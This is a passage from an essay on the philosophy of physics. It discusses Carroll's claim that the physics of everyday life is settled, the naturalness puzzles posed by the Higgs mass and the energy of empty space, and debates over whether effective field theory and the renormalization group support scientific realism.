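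He admits that he cannot be certain that consciousness needs no new physics, just as he cannot be certain that angels do not push the planets along. But he thinks the comparison "is not really a close call". One hypothesis is that brains are very complicated, which everyone already accepts. The other is that some unspecified influence changes how their atoms behave, which no measurement favours. This is a good reason to bet on known physics, but it is a judgment about plausibility and is much less precise than the calculation for energies above the cutoff.

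### Could a physicist in 1900 have said the same?

Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) objects that leading thinkers could have made Carroll's claim at many times in history, including after Newton. Everyday life has also changed, and now includes computer chips and satellite navigation, which depends on relativity.

Carroll replies that such a claim would have been easy to refute a century ago, because Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations could not explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. He says that one everyday phenomenon that conflicts with the Standard Model or general relativity would refute him today, but nobody has found one.

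One of Kelvin's two clouds, the heat that gases absorb, illustrates Carroll's point better than the Sun does, because Kelvin thought he had already explained sunlight. The accepted theory of gases plainly contradicted measurements of a substance as familiar as air, whereas the known conflicts today mostly concern cosmic distances or rare particles.

Kelvin's explanation of sunlight still shows that an account of something complicated can seem adequate when it is wrong. A reader of Preposterous Universe imagined physicists who never discovered quantum mechanics and treated chemistry as fundamental. These physicists could study photosynthesis for years without noticing anything wrong, and blame every gap in their explanation on the complexity of plants. The reader suggested that living cells might likewise use some effect that physicists have not discovered.

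The fifth and sixth premises are the best answer to this. An unknown influence in a cell would have to move electrons or nuclei, and physicists have studied both under conditions simple enough that a failed prediction could not be blamed on complexity. The imaginary physicists had no such experiments. Had they heated a gas or looked at the light from a hydrogen lamp, they would have found that something was wrong.

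### Two numbers of the wrong size

Effective field theory has failed in one important respect. Carroll's argument relies on corrections that shrink as the cutoff Λ rises, but two other quantities should grow with it. High-energy variations of the fields contribute an amount proportional to Λ² to the square of the Higgs boson's mass, and one proportional to Λ⁴ to the energy density of empty space. Physicists call a theory *natural* if its constants have roughly the sizes such estimates suggest, without very precise cancellations.

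The Higgs boson has a mass of about 1.25 × 10¹¹ eV. According to Koberinski, a strict standard of naturalness implies that new physics should appear below about 10¹² eV, and a looser one allows up to 10¹⁵ eV. This was one reason physicists expected the partner particles of supersymmetry, which the Large Hadron Collider has not found. But the close agreement between the Standard Model and precise measurements suggests a cutoff far above 10¹⁵ eV. Two applications of the same method therefore give conflicting estimates of where the theory will fail.

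If the cutoff is at 10²⁸ eV, where physicists expect quantum gravity to matter, the contributions to the square of the Higgs mass are nearly 10³⁴ times larger than the measured value and would have to cancel almost perfectly.

The mismatch is worse for the energy of empty space. If the cosmological constant is this energy, its observed density corresponds to an energy scale of only about 0.002 eV. A cutoff of 10¹² eV gives an estimate about 60 powers of ten too large, and a cutoff of 10²⁸ eV gives one about 120 powers too large. Even a cutoff of 10⁹ eV, Carroll's upper bound for everyday life, gives an estimate about 46 powers of ten too large, so exotic high-energy physics cannot be the only cause.

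Koberinski considers four responses. Physicists can keep looking for a natural theory, or accept that the constants have unnatural values. They can also keep using the method for the Standard Model but stop expecting it to reveal anything about a successor. He favours the fourth and most radical response, that the successor will not be an effective field theory.

Others doubt that the Higgs mass is a problem. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (Rosaler and Harlander, 2018) criticises the usual reasoning about naturalness for treating the value of the mass at the cutoff as physically special, even though experimenters measure the mass only at ordinary energies. On this view, there may be no remarkable cancellation to explain.

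Both anomalies weaken forecasts of the next discovery more than they weaken Carroll's argument. He uses the measured values of the Higgs mass and the cosmological constant, whatever their origin, and the interactions that could affect chemistry still shrink as the cutoff rises. Koberinski also gives the example of an effective field theory of vibrations in a crystal, which correctly predicts that it will fail at about the distance between atoms, even though the underlying atomic theory is outside the effective field theory framework.

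The energy of empty space is still a reason not to rely completely on effective field theory. Physicists used well-tested principles to estimate how quantum fields affect gravity and got an absurd answer, and they do not know which principle is wrong. So far the mistake has shown up only in the expansion of the universe. It is reasonable to expect that correcting it will not affect chemistry, because chemists' predictions do not depend on the energy of empty space, but effective field theory does not prove this.

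### Does the method show what exists?

Some philosophers think effective field theory can also answer Stanford's challenge to say in advance which parts of a theory will survive. *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism* (Fraser, 2018) relies on the *renormalization group*, a method for lowering the cutoff in small steps. At each step, physicists average over the highest remaining energies and adjust the theory's constants so its predictions at lower energies stay the same. Theories that start out very different become nearly identical at low energies.

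Fraser proposes believing in the features that stay the same whatever happens at high energies. His main candidates are correlations between the values of a field at widely separated points. He compares this to the theory of fluids, which is wrong about water at the scale of atoms but right about how it flows. He thinks this puts physicists in a better position with the Standard Model than Newton was in with gravity, since Newton couldn't tell which parts of his theory would last.

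Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, makes a similar case with an example from calculations of the strong force. Physicists often replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. Doing this in the simplest way to a theory of one fermion (the class of particle that includes electrons and quarks) produces a theory of 16. Unlike the original particle, the 15 extra ones depend on the grid's spacing and how physicists construct it. Physicists therefore have good reason to dismiss the extra particles without waiting for a better theory. Williams compares this with Jean Perrin's case for molecules, which was convincing because several independent experiments gave the same number of molecules in a given amount of substance.

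The grid example is a clear success for selective realism, but it rules out only particles that physicists introduced themselves. Ruling out a mistaken belief about nature, such as belief in the ether, is harder.

Ruetsche (2018), in *Renormalization Group Realism*, argues that the renormalization group only makes the pessimist's doubt "retreat a level". The method compares theories within a certain space of possible theories, but a successor may lie outside that space. In a remark that Rosaler and Harlander quote, she says that nature "isn't beholden to respect those assumptions". Fraser concedes that this is a real concern for quantum gravity, and that his argument may in the end face the problem of unconceived alternatives. Koberinski goes further than Ruetsche and thinks the two anomalies are positive evidence that the successor lies outside the space.

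This is the catch-all hypothesis again. The renormalization group deals with a vast number of theories that nobody has written down, which no historical argument can do. But the catch-all also includes kinds of theories that nobody has conceived, and the method gives no probability for those.

Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, raises a more technical doubt about why the extra interactions fade away. The coefficient of an interaction with n = 2 has units of 1/energy². To track how it changes as the cutoff falls, physicists first multiply it by the square of an energy to get a pure number. They normally use the current cutoff as that energy, so the number shrinks at each step partly because the cutoff does. If they used a fixed energy instead, that part of the shrinkage would disappear. She asks whether a choice made for convenience can explain the physical fact that the Standard Model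 needs so few kinds of interaction.

Her question about that explanation is fair, but it does not undermine the estimates in Carroll's argument. Those estimates use the energy of the actual process, which physicists do not choose for convenience. Fermi's constant stayed the same whatever units or cutoff physicists chose, and the interaction it describes was still feeble in beta decay and strong near 10¹¹ eV.

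If what happens at short distances barely affects what happens at long ones, experimenters could learn very little about the short ones. *Scale invaders and the ascent of pessimism*, a talk abstract from the Tricontinental Quantum Fundamentals Seminar, suggests that physicists should hope for exceptions, even though such exceptions would cause trouble for realists.

Even if the framework is right, it is hard to say what a realist should believe in. The Standard Model describes fields that vary continuously, however short the distance. Rivat points out that an effective theory's success supports no claims about distances too short for the theory to be reliable, so it cannot show that such fields exist exactly as described. He also finds difficulties with believing in particles, correlations or fields on a grid. Fraser admits that correlations are so closely tied to experimental results that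 believing in them may be little more than believing the predictions.

Recent work has not settled this. Rivat (2025), in *Still no peace on the lattice*, argues that grid versions of realistic theories differ too much from the continuous versions to stand in for them, and reproduce too few of their successes to replace them. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (2025) endorses Williams's position and applies effective theories to cosmology, while *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) questions whether realists can treat spacetime in this way. Ladyman and Lorenzetti, in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, combine the approach with structural realism. Weingarten (2026) makes the more modest claim that the deliberate simplifications in effective theories can contribute to understanding even though they misdescribe the world.

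Rivat suggests attaching a scale to each claim about what exists. A physicist would then say that electrons exist at distances above about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, and make no claim about what exists at shorter distances. This statement could survive a completely new account of what an electron is, if the new account still produces something that behaves like an electron at the larger distances.
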